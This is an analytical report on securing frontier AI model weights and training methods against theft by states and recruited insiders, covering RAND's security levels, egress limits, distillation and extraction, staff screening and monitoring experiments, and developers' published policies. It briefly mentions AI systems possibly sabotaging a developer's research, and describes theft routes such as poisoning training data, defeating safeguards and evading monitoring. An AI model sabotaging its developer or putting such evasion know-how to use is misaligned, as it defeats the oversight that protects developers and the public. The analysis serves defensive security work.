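Egress limits are much easier to impose on a research site than on a public service. If a token is about four bytes, one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people at 50 tokens a second each. If a site holding a one-terabyte model could send out only 5 per cent of the model's size in data each year, it could send about 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people. A company with millions of users would need a great many such sites, and a thief who could reach several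 of them could take a different part of the model from each.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first view for a research cluster that returns short results to a few dozen people, and the second for a popular chatbot.

A limit on the network also doesn't stop an employee who can reach the machines in person. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, although a guard can look for the drive. The limit also doesn't help if someone has left a second copy of the weights on a less protected computer, so RAND wants developers to reduce the number of copies and store them only on servers.

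The second premise is therefore true only of poorly protected sites. Where a site strictly limits how much data can leave, a model's size makes it harder to steal than a chip recipe, which a patient employee can write down.

### Running the stolen model

To run stolen model weights, a recipient needs enough AI chips to hold them in memory. Ten chips with 100 gigabytes each can hold a terabyte, and a few more provide room for intermediate calculations. Any state with a serious interest in AI can obtain that many. A chip factory, by contrast, costs billions of dollars, and SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machine at any price.

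Limited computing power restricts what a state can do with a stolen model more than whether the state can run it. Suppose a dozen chips can serve 100 people at once. An intelligence agency using the model to search for weaknesses in foreign software might manage with a few hundred chips. A national service with a million simultaneous users would need 120,000. Using thousands of copies of the model to do AI research would require chips to run the copies and more for their experiments.

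Export controls on chips could prevent a country from building an industry on stolen model weights, but they offer little protection against small, secret uses. Aschenbrenner doubts that a chip shortage would last, arguing that China may be able to build larger data centres than the United States because it can add electricity supply more easily.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen AI models lose their advantage much faster than stolen chip processes, because other developers keep releasing better models. A stolen chip process can earn money for years. SMIC began volume production of 28-nanometre chips about four years after TSMC and still found customers.

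Some AI models have weights that anyone can download for free. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a cheap model with sophisticated coding abilities, published weights and few safeguards. The closer such models come to matching the best closed ones, the less a thief gains by stealing a closed model.

Suppose a thief starts copying a model as soon as it is released, and an egress limit of one megabit a second makes the copy take 93 days. If freely downloadable models are three months behind, an equally good one will be available by the time the copy is complete. If they are a year behind, the thief's backer will still have a lead of about nine months. An egress limit can therefore be worthwhile even if it only slows a theft.

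Free models may soon catch up with those already on sale, but stolen weights can still be valuable for two reasons. First, an insider might take a model that the company has not released. Second, a state could study a stolen model to find inputs that defeat its safeguards, then use them against the developer's customers. Those inputs stay useful for as long as the customers keep using the model.

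Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much. He worried about the later theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A country far behind could then use copies of that model to invent the next generation of methods, and the developer would lose its lead. In that case the fourth premise would hold even if the model was out of date within months, because the recipient would have used those months to build a successor. How much the recipient gained would still depend on how many experiments its chips could run.

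### How RAND built its threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what resources. RAND based its model on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Only two specialised in insider threats.

The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
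- breaking the access control system
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching data or networks thought to be out of reach, for example by eavesdropping
- entering buildings or handling machines without permission
- attacking suppliers
- human intelligence, which means working through people

RAND included an attack method if it found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several said they knew of secret cases. Most of the methods have a public example, such as when attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. These examples are good evidence that the methods work against organisations that take security seriously, but they are not evidence that a state has used the methods to steal a leading model's weights.

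RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required espionage, but Mistral's shows that a developer's insiders include employees of other companies.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Many commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion, not an average. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states.

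#### The five security levels

Each security level is meant to stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. The table gives RAND's definitions of the attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, and a few of the measures each level adds.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
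| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Interfaces that make copying hard, two-person authorisation for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Egress limits built into hardware, no phones near the weights |
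| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a leading state's resources | Weights on an isolated network or in special tamper-proof hardware, nobody alone with the system |

The budgets make the levels look more exact than they are, because nobody has measured how often 100 specialists with $10 million can defeat an SL4 system. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the basic requirements for SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

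In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If AI lets ten people do the work of 100, a criminal group with $1 million could become as dangerous as some intelligence agencies were in 2024.

### Insiders in RAND's levels

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3, alongside criminal gangs, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. An insider usually has much less money and technical skill than a gang but already has access, and RAND judged that defending against either would cost about the same.

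The main SL3 defence is to prevent even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Most researchers need to use a model or adjust it, which they can do through software that returns results without giving them the file. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data can leave the system. At most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. These figures are expert judgements. Some interviewees wanted a total in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

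RAND also suggests giving each researcher a monthly allowance of about a gigabyte of output. Using the whole allowance for theft, one person would need 83 years to steal a terabyte, and 50 people working together would need 20 months. Recruiting 50 engineers without one of them reporting it would be very hard.

An insider recruited by an intelligence service is closer to the attackers RAND describes at SL4 and SL5 than to those at SL3. RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a disgruntled employee with few resources, whereas an intelligence service can supply money, training and software vulnerabilities that nobody else has discovered. A company that stops at SL3 has prepared for an engineer like Ding, who acted largely by himself, but not for one backed by a state.

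RAND notes that a recruiter doesn't have to reveal which state, if any, he works for. He can invent an employer and a purpose that suit the target's beliefs. For example, he could tell an engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive that he wants to expose them, or tell one who thinks AI is advancing too fast that he wants to slow it down. An employee could then unknowingly help a government she would have refused to help. RAND gives no figures for how often this works in AI companies.

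It cites a U.S. Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the research that Shaw and Sellers reviewed, about twice that share of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention, although the two figures measure different things.

### Work on the highest level since 2024

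In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It thought existing products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. One expert told RAND that even classified networks meant to have no outside connection recorded about 300 unintended communications a year.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that developers could now build SL5 sites for running finished models with proven technology. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts, linked partly by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified.

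The difference from 2024 is partly that the task is narrower. The proposed sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could not run an ordinary research programme in one, because researchers need to change a model and look inside it. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes next, so the claim that such sites would withstand a state is still an engineering judgement.

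Other groups are turning the levels into detailed requirements. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project in which more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, national security bodies and elsewhere are drafting an SL5 standard. The standard covers insiders as well as hacking, buildings and suppliers. A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included talks on an SL5 supplement for data centres and a RAND standard for SL3. That month NIST also published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft study of data centre threats.

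TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a bleaker assessment, that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could stop a capable state from stealing weights. The assessment, based partly on conversations with insiders, is consistent with RAND's 2024 statements about SL5, but no public test or known theft confirms it.

### Methods that fit on a page

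An egress limit that makes a terabyte take three months to leave does not usefully protect a training method. Even at 890 bits a second, the tightest of the limits above, a page of text takes only 27 seconds to send, and an engineer who remembers the page doesn't need the network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study what they call algorithmic insights, which include training methods and techniques for running a finished model more cheaply or getting better answers from it. An insight might be a trick that an engineer can explain in a few sentences or a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Small ones can be extremely valuable. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, rests on an idea that someone could leak in a conversation at a party.

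The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most come from the earlier list for weights, but six are new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away

A microphone in a meeting room could capture a complete training method, but it is of little direct use for stealing a terabyte of weights. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan recorded executives at OpenAI, and he has pleaded not guilty. If he did record them, he put secrets such as methods and business plans at risk.

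In May 2025 RAND consulted 20 experts at a workshop. They gave human intelligence the highest priority and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and RAND converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts considered the attack feasible, not that it is likely to succeed. Their concern about people fits the trials, in which nearly all the insiders took documents or know-how.

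#### Dividing up what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing secrets so that few people know a complete set. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At the fourth, the most sensitive insights require two people to be present, and staff face strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth forbids anyone to work in more than one of the top compartments and may require living quarters on site.

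Confining researchers to compartments would make their work much harder. Progress in AI often comes from combining ideas about data, training and hardware, and a researcher confined to one compartment may never hear the idea she needs. Experts who wanted the strictest measures mostly accepted this drawback, but they disagreed with the others about whether any insight was important enough to justify it.

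Stolen methods are also harder to use than stolen weights. The recipient needs chips, data and engineers able to apply them, and may lack the tacit knowledge of what to do when a training run goes wrong. But a good method can improve every model the recipient builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, the technique that made chatbots much more helpful. A company that stole this technique before it was published could have used it to improve all its later models, although the theft would not have given it a finished model.

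### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting methods first

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that methods already needed protection at least as urgently as weights. He wrote that developers were then inventing the techniques for much more powerful AI, so stealing them could matter years before there was a powerful model to steal. He also thought leading companies had stopped publishing their best work, so American developers would pull far ahead if they could keep it secret.

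He estimated that the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. The estimate starts from measured progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, the value of a lead in methods is:

equivalent increase in computing power = 2^(months of lead ÷ 8)

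A three-month lead gives an advantage of only 1.3 times, and a seven-month lead 1.8 times. A tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 27 months, and a hundredfold advantage about 53 months. Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would be years ahead, but only the halving time comes from data.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has since cast doubt on that forecast. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public reports suggest that its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using roughly a tenth of the computing power. But benchmark scores don't directly measure the gap in methods, and they can't show why a developer with fewer chips is only slightly behind. Its methods may be as good as the leader's, or it may have learned from the leader's published answers or stolen something.

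Methods also become outdated, and competitors discover many of them independently. Some are visible from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as an example of an idea that rivals could easily notice and reproduce. DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025 and described the training method, although Aschenbrenner had expected new techniques of roughly this kind to be among the secrets that kept China behind. A subtle improvement to data preparation may not be visible from outside and could stay secret for years.

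A stolen method that halves the computing power needed for training is most valuable to a country that can't buy more chips. But the shortage also reduces the method's value, because the country needs chips to test whether the method works with its own data and to train a large model with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipient without enough chips might still sell the method to someone who has them.

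Aschenbrenner accepts that security may slow research but argues that it is still worthwhile. If strict measures slow American progress by 10 per cent, keeping the other 90 per cent as a national advantage is better than losing all of it to leaks. This argument assumes that every secret leaks without the measures and none leaks with them. If many of the secrets would have stayed safe anyway, or would soon have become public, the measures preserve much less of an advantage for the same 10 per cent slowdown.

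He is more convincing about how the secrets leave. By his account, in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important ones, staff discussed them at parties, and a Chinese company could have offered any of them $100 million to move. These are an insider's impressions rather than measurements. He also observes that perhaps only dozens of people need to know the exact details of a breakthrough, and that trading firms protect strategies an employee could explain in an hour. This suggests that a developer can keep some methods secret without military-style security.

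On present evidence, methods are harder to protect than weights, but they aren't necessarily worth more. A company with a short lead in methods and an exceptionally capable unreleased model would have good reason to protect the model first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that a developer might choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods.

### Distillation needs no insider

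A rival can sometimes get much of a model's value through distillation, which involves putting many questions to the model as a customer and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models. A rival who does this without permission doesn't need to steal the weights or get help from an insider.

RAND lists distillation as an attack and suggests limiting how fast each customer can receive answers. At 100 tokens a second, one account could collect about 260 million tokens a month, and 1,000 accounts could collect about 260 billion. Developers can look for unusual patterns across many accounts, but a legitimate business may also ask many questions.

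In a related attack, called extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, using ordinary customer access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how feasible it is to extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

A state can use distillation to imitate a model that is already on sale, so it has less reason to recruit someone to steal it. It would risk an agent, and possibly a diplomatic crisis, for the difference between the original and a decent imitation. But distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, and it reveals little about how the developer trained it. A state that wanted an unreleased model or an unpublished method would still need a hacker or an insider.

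## Experiments on screening and monitoring staff

Egress limits and compartments restrict what any recruited insider can take. To identify insiders, employers can question staff or monitor their computer use. Researchers usually test these methods by asking volunteers to lie or act as thieves, because employers rarely know which of their staff are really passing on secrets.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

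A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from changes in those signs whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen staff, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

The reviewers measured accuracy using 57 studies. All of them involved a specific incident, typically a mock crime, so both the examiner and the subject knew what the lie would be about. Screening is harder because the examiner has no incident to ask about. A typical question is whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An engineer who once told a consultant why her company had changed a supplier might not know whether the honest answer was yes.

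The Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means there is a 90% chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. If the examiners set a low threshold for failing, they catch eight spies but also flag 1,598 loyal employees. If they set a high one, they flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight spies.

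At the high threshold, the test gives the right result for more than 99.5 per cent of employees, but a test that passed everyone, and so caught nobody, would be right for 99.9 per cent.

Real polygraph screening would probably do worse than the example. The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 in the laboratory data and expected accuracy in actual screening to be lower still.

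### Five recruits among 5,000 staff

The false alarms in this example come mostly from the base rate, the share of staff who are passing on secrets. At one in 1,000, even a small error rate among the innocent produces far more flags than there are spies. The chance that a flagged person is a recruit is:

chance = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of recruits the test catches, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. At the low threshold, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16, so a flagged person has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a recruit.

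An AI company with 5,000 staff and five recruits has the same base rate, so the Council's numbers simply halve:

| Group and threshold | Recruits caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 staff, low threshold | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 staff, high threshold | 2 of 10 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |
| 5,000 staff, low threshold | 4 of 5 | 799 | About 1 in 200 |
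| 5,000 staff, high threshold | 1 of 5 | About 20 | About 1 in 20 |

Nobody knows how many recruits such a company has. If it has none, the low threshold still flags about 800 people, and investigators can't tell from the results that all of them are innocent. A test that caught four of the five recruits could flag only four innocent employees if half of the people it flagged were to be recruits. Its false alarm rate would have to be 0.08 per cent, about 200 times lower than in the Council's example.

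A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In that case, retesting the 803 flagged employees at the same threshold would leave about three recruits and 128 innocent people still flagged. But someone who fails because polygraphs make her anxious will probably be anxious the second time too. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different kinds of test, but found no serious research on doing so for security screening.

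A company could also test only the people with the most dangerous access. If one of 100 staff who can run code on the model weights is a recruit, the low threshold would flag about 16 innocent people and have an 80 per cent chance of catching the recruit. This is a more manageable number to investigate, but testing only this group would miss a recruit who worked on training methods and had no access to the weights. The Department of Energy narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

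The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening staff. It thought they might still deter some people or lead others to confess, because people believe they work. But managers who share that belief may relax other precautions. The Council also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react to the test the way liars are expected to. An AI company that suspected its Chinese staff and then tested them could therefore get results that seemed to confirm its suspicions.

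### Simulated companies

Monitoring software can check for unusual behaviour every day. Researchers rarely get access to a company's records to test it, so many use the CERT data, a set of simulated computer records from Carnegie Mellon University.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer describe how they made the data for a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. They simulated the records that sensors on every workstation in a large organisation would collect over 500 days. Each simulated employee had friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction. In one scenario, layoffs shrink a team and a remaining member becomes unhappy. He starts arriving at less regular times and uploads company documents to Dropbox to use for his own gain.

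A detector that links irregular arrivals to uploads will do well on this scenario because the programmers wrote that link into it. Its success would not show that real thieves behave this way. Glasser and Lindauer say that simulated data can test whether software finds, for example, the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those users are more likely to steal.

The researchers who made the data had no comparable real records to work from, and they call their choice of settings "largely ad hoc". The data was also cleaner than the real records the programme later used, and it contained few distinct kinds of theft because the researchers had to write each one by hand. All of this makes it easier to get a high score on the data.

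Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tested how well such scores carry over. They had language models play the staff of three 20-person organisations, including some who carried out attacks. Five security experts then rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of several data sets on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, the new data 4.20, and records of real students in a security competition 4.25.

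Four existing detectors did well when Yu and colleagues trained and tested them on CERT data, with F1 scores from 0.91 to 0.96. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. But when the researchers ran the CERT-trained detectors on the new data, three of the four flagged everything, including the activity of every innocent employee.

The new data are also simulated, and about 30 per cent of the test cases were attacks, a far higher share than any real company would see. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that CERT scores are fragile than that a detector trained on the newer data would work in a real company.

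*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false alarms on the CERT dataset from about 80 a day to six. It describes CERT as data from a real enterprise, but the dataset is synthetic.

### Staged thefts in a real company's records

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) used monitoring records from an unnamed company. The records covered the logins, files, emails, instant messages, printing and web use of about 5,500 people, who together produced about 5.5 million recorded actions a day.

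An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, invented thefts based on known cases and added traces of them to real users' records. In the main scenario, three insiders plotted over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The red team altered the records of 13 users in September 2012 and six in October. The researchers learned who those users were only after submitting their results.

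One method had an AUC of 0.979 on the October data. AUC is the same measure as the polygraph's accuracy index, and here it is the chance that a randomly chosen day of staged theft ranks above a randomly chosen innocent day. Yet only two of the 50 days ranked most suspicious were staged thefts. The top 1,000 included 11 of the 44 staged days, and the top 5,000 included 37.

The base rate explains how both figures can be true. An AUC of 0.979 means that, on average, about 2 per cent of innocent days rank above a day of theft. In a month, 5,500 people work more than 100,000 days between them, so 2 per cent is more than 2,000 innocent days.

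Ranking people by their behaviour over the whole month reduced investigators' work. The best such method ranked the six October targets between 30th and 228th. Investigators would have had to look at 222 innocent people, about 4 per cent of the staff, to reach all six. Senator and colleagues expected that finding one conspirator would lead analysts to the others, but this does not help when a recruit works alone.

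A detector built to look for someone leading a group of thieves did much better among the cases it ranked highest. Nine of the 50 employee-days it ranked highest in September involved staged thefts. But it did not rank 33 of that month's 98 staged employee-days at all, because they did not fit the assumptions built into it. A detector that looked for unusual web use did no better than chance because the staged thieves rarely used the web. An employer therefore gets the best results when it correctly guesses how the next thief will behave.

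The researchers treated all of the company's real activity as innocent. This was a reasonable approximation, but if someone at the company was stealing, the study would have counted a correct alarm about them as false. The study also compared many methods, so the best results may partly reflect luck. Young, Memory and colleagues, from the same team, later used eight months of records and scenarios that the system's designers had not anticipated. They report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that a combination of methods could detect a large variety of these scenarios.

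### Volunteers at Google

The most relevant test for an AI company took place inside Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to spot unusual access to documents, data tables and internal websites.

Facade compares the people who usually open a file with the colleagues of the person opening it now. The suspicion score is low if a phone designer opens a plan that only other phone designers read, but higher if someone in an unrelated team opens it. The engineers trained the system without examples of theft, using real pairings of people and files as examples of normal behaviour and random pairings as examples of suspicious behaviour.

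Fifteen employees then spent two weeks acting as malicious insiders. They chose their own targets and used the access they already had to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They didn't take any data out of the company, so the exercise tested whether Facade could detect the search, not the removal of files.

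Google has more than 100,000 employees, and Facade processes about 10 billion events a year. Analysts would have to examine about 2,700 events a day to check just the most suspicious one in 10,000. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore ranked people by their past week's activity, and assumed that analysts would investigate the ten most suspicious people each day and recognise any volunteer among them. With this method, Facade found three or four of the 15 volunteers.

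Investigating ten people a day for two weeks means about 140 investigations, or roughly 40 for each volunteer found. That is far fewer than the polygraph's 200 flags per spy at the low threshold, but the system still missed at least 11 of the 15 volunteers. An AI company of 5,000 that investigated the same share of its staff would check about one person every two days. If Google's detection rate held there, the company would find about one of its five recruits, provided all five looked for secrets outside their own work.

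### Language models that read the records

Language models can read emails, chat messages and technical logs together and explain why something looks suspicious. Most published tests of this ability still use simulated records.

In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify entries in the CERT data. On one version of the data, their system caught 98.7 per cent of malicious entries and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of innocent ones. They had refined its instructions using 4,000 entries from that same version, which may have made the system look more accurate than it is. With the same instructions, another model caught 99.1 per cent of malicious entries but wrongly flagged 64 per cent of innocent ones.

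A false alarm rate of 2.2 per cent is high for software that runs every day. If the software checked each employee of a 5,000-person company once a day, security staff would receive about 110 false alarms daily. Checking every log entry could produce far more, since each person generates many entries a day.

Li and colleagues also installed the system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, where they estimate that it cut the number of log samples engineers had to analyse by about 90 per cent. They do not report how many real insiders it caught or missed there, so the reduction does not show how well the system detects insiders.

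In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a small simulated company. In the main comparison, all ten models identified both thieves, one disgruntled and one malicious. Before any thefts began, eight of the models wrongly escalated one of the 48 innocent staff (about 2 per cent), and the worst escalated 39.

The malicious employee also telephoned a colleague and then logged in to that colleague's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight treated the colleague as a suspect, although he had been working normally on his own devices that day. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him. An employer that acted on the other models' conclusions might have suspended a victim who could help explain what had happened.

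Two thieves in one simulated company are too few to estimate a detection rate. The records also contained clues that real logs might lack, such as a field linking the last step of a data theft to the first. But the experiment does show why an investigator needs to check a model's reasoning as well as its alarm, since a recruit who can make a colleague look guilty can delay being caught.

### Testing the approach itself

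All of these monitoring experiments begin after someone has decided to steal. To study recruitment, a company could choose employees at random and train half of them. It could then send all of them fake consultancy offers and compare how many people in each group replied and how many told the security team.

Replies to a fake recruiter would be hard to interpret. David Zheng agreed to give a paid lecture in China, which was not in itself a crime, and someone who answers a recruiter may only be curious about the salary. An employer also can't ethically keep up the pretence until an employee hands over a real secret, so the experiment would measure only whether employees are willing to talk to a recruiter.

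Reports would be more useful. Suppose a recruiter contacts 20 engineers at one company and each independently has the same chance of reporting it. The chance that the company hears about the approach is:

chance = 1 − (1 − r)^20

If each engineer has a 2 per cent chance of reporting an approach, the company has a 33 per cent chance of finding out. If training raises the reporting rate to 10 per cent, the company's chance rises to 88 per cent. These reporting rates are illustrative, since neither the polygraph review nor the monitoring trials measured how often staff report an approach. They suggest, however, that training could be worthwhile even if most employees ignored it.

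A false alarm also does less harm when an employee reports a suspicious message, because suspicion falls on the sender rather than a colleague. If the sender is an honest recruiter, the security team has lost an hour. But reporting only works against someone who approaches several people or picks one who refuses. Chen Li-ming, for example, asked former colleagues at TSMC, and they agreed.

### The insider who stays within the job

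The volunteers at Google looked for secrets outside their normal work, and the red team's staged thieves copied files to removable drives. A recruit may not need to do either. An engineer who tunes one part of a process recipe has to read its settings every week, and an AI researcher has to know the results of her own experiments. If either of them remembers this information and describes it to someone at home, their computer records will look the same as an honest colleague's.

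Better software can't solve this problem if it has only those records. When recruits and honest staff behave identically at work, the software flags the same share of each group, so s equals f in the formula above. The chance that a flagged person is a recruit is then b, the base rate. At a company with five recruits among 5,000 staff, that is one in 1,000, the same as for an employee picked at random.

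Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for catching employees who misuse sensitive files directly related to their own work, and say Google relies on other defences for that. Facade was already in use when Linwei Ding copied documents about the data centres he worked on, which shows how much this limitation could matter.

Ding copied and uploaded files, which other software might have noticed. Handwritten notes, like those the Samsung researcher allegedly made, leave less for software to find, and someone who relied on memory alone would leave nothing for it to find. A polygraph could in principle detect such a person because it depends on answers instead of computer records, but it would also produce false alarms like those in the Council's example. Otherwise an employer has to look for evidence outside its own systems, such as an unexplained payment, a report from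 a colleague or a rival's product that too closely resembles the employer's.

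## What AI developers and regulators require against insiders

An employer that can't reliably identify a recruited insider can still limit what any one employee can take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make many of the most capable AI models, have each published documents on how they protect their model weights, but they differ a good deal in which insiders they claim to protect against.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

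Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set out protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, but not states that targeted the company specifically, for instance by compromising an insider.

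A footnote limited Anthropic's promise about employees to "basic" insider risk, excluding sophisticated and state-compromised insiders. A basic insider has no access, lasting or temporary, to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it. The standard therefore left out the people best placed to copy the weights. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, even an unskilled engineer would count as sophisticated if they could request an hour on one of those systems.

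The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in the 2026 version explains why Anthropic widened the exclusion. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, an input that defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For models that speed up AI research, it worried mainly that the AI systems themselves might sabotage the company's work.

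This reasoning is sound for a weapons scenario that depends on many users. It is much weaker for a state that wants the model for its own use, because that state needs only one thief. If 40 people can access the weights, its intelligence service can study all 40 and try to recruit any of them.

Critics also dispute which people outside the company the promise covered. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that it covers staff at Anthropic's cloud partners. This matters because a data centre technician employed by another company may have physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

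### A stronger standard, with conditions

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but no longer defines which insiders they must withstand. It recommends much stronger measures for models that could replace all its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Security should be roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations, and developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone up to the chief executive.

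These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, however, Anthropic commits to delaying its own work until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

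Anthropic's unconditional plans rely more on monitoring and research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It could therefore have to decide within months whether to apply the stronger standard alone.

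### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI lists safeguards but does not say what class of insider they should stop. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. It encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and requires several people to approve access. An auditor could check whether these measures exist, but OpenAI has not published a standard for judging whether they are enough to stop a recruited engineer.

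OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework for severe risks, which requires security controls for models with high capabilities in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version did not yet specify how to respond to capabilities at the highest level, "Critical".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could add to the risk of severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These include a dedicated insider risk team and background checks for staff with sensitive access. Google recommends level 3, which may include preventing anyone from gaining access alone, once its models have substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends level 4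 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but says the whole field must adopt that level.

Google follows RAND's goals for each security level but not its list of concrete measures. Google can also judge weaker security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every company used that test, they could all pass with poor security. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Level 2+ but objects that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

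None of the three companies claims that its current safeguards would stop an employee who has legitimate access to the weights and the backing of a capable state.

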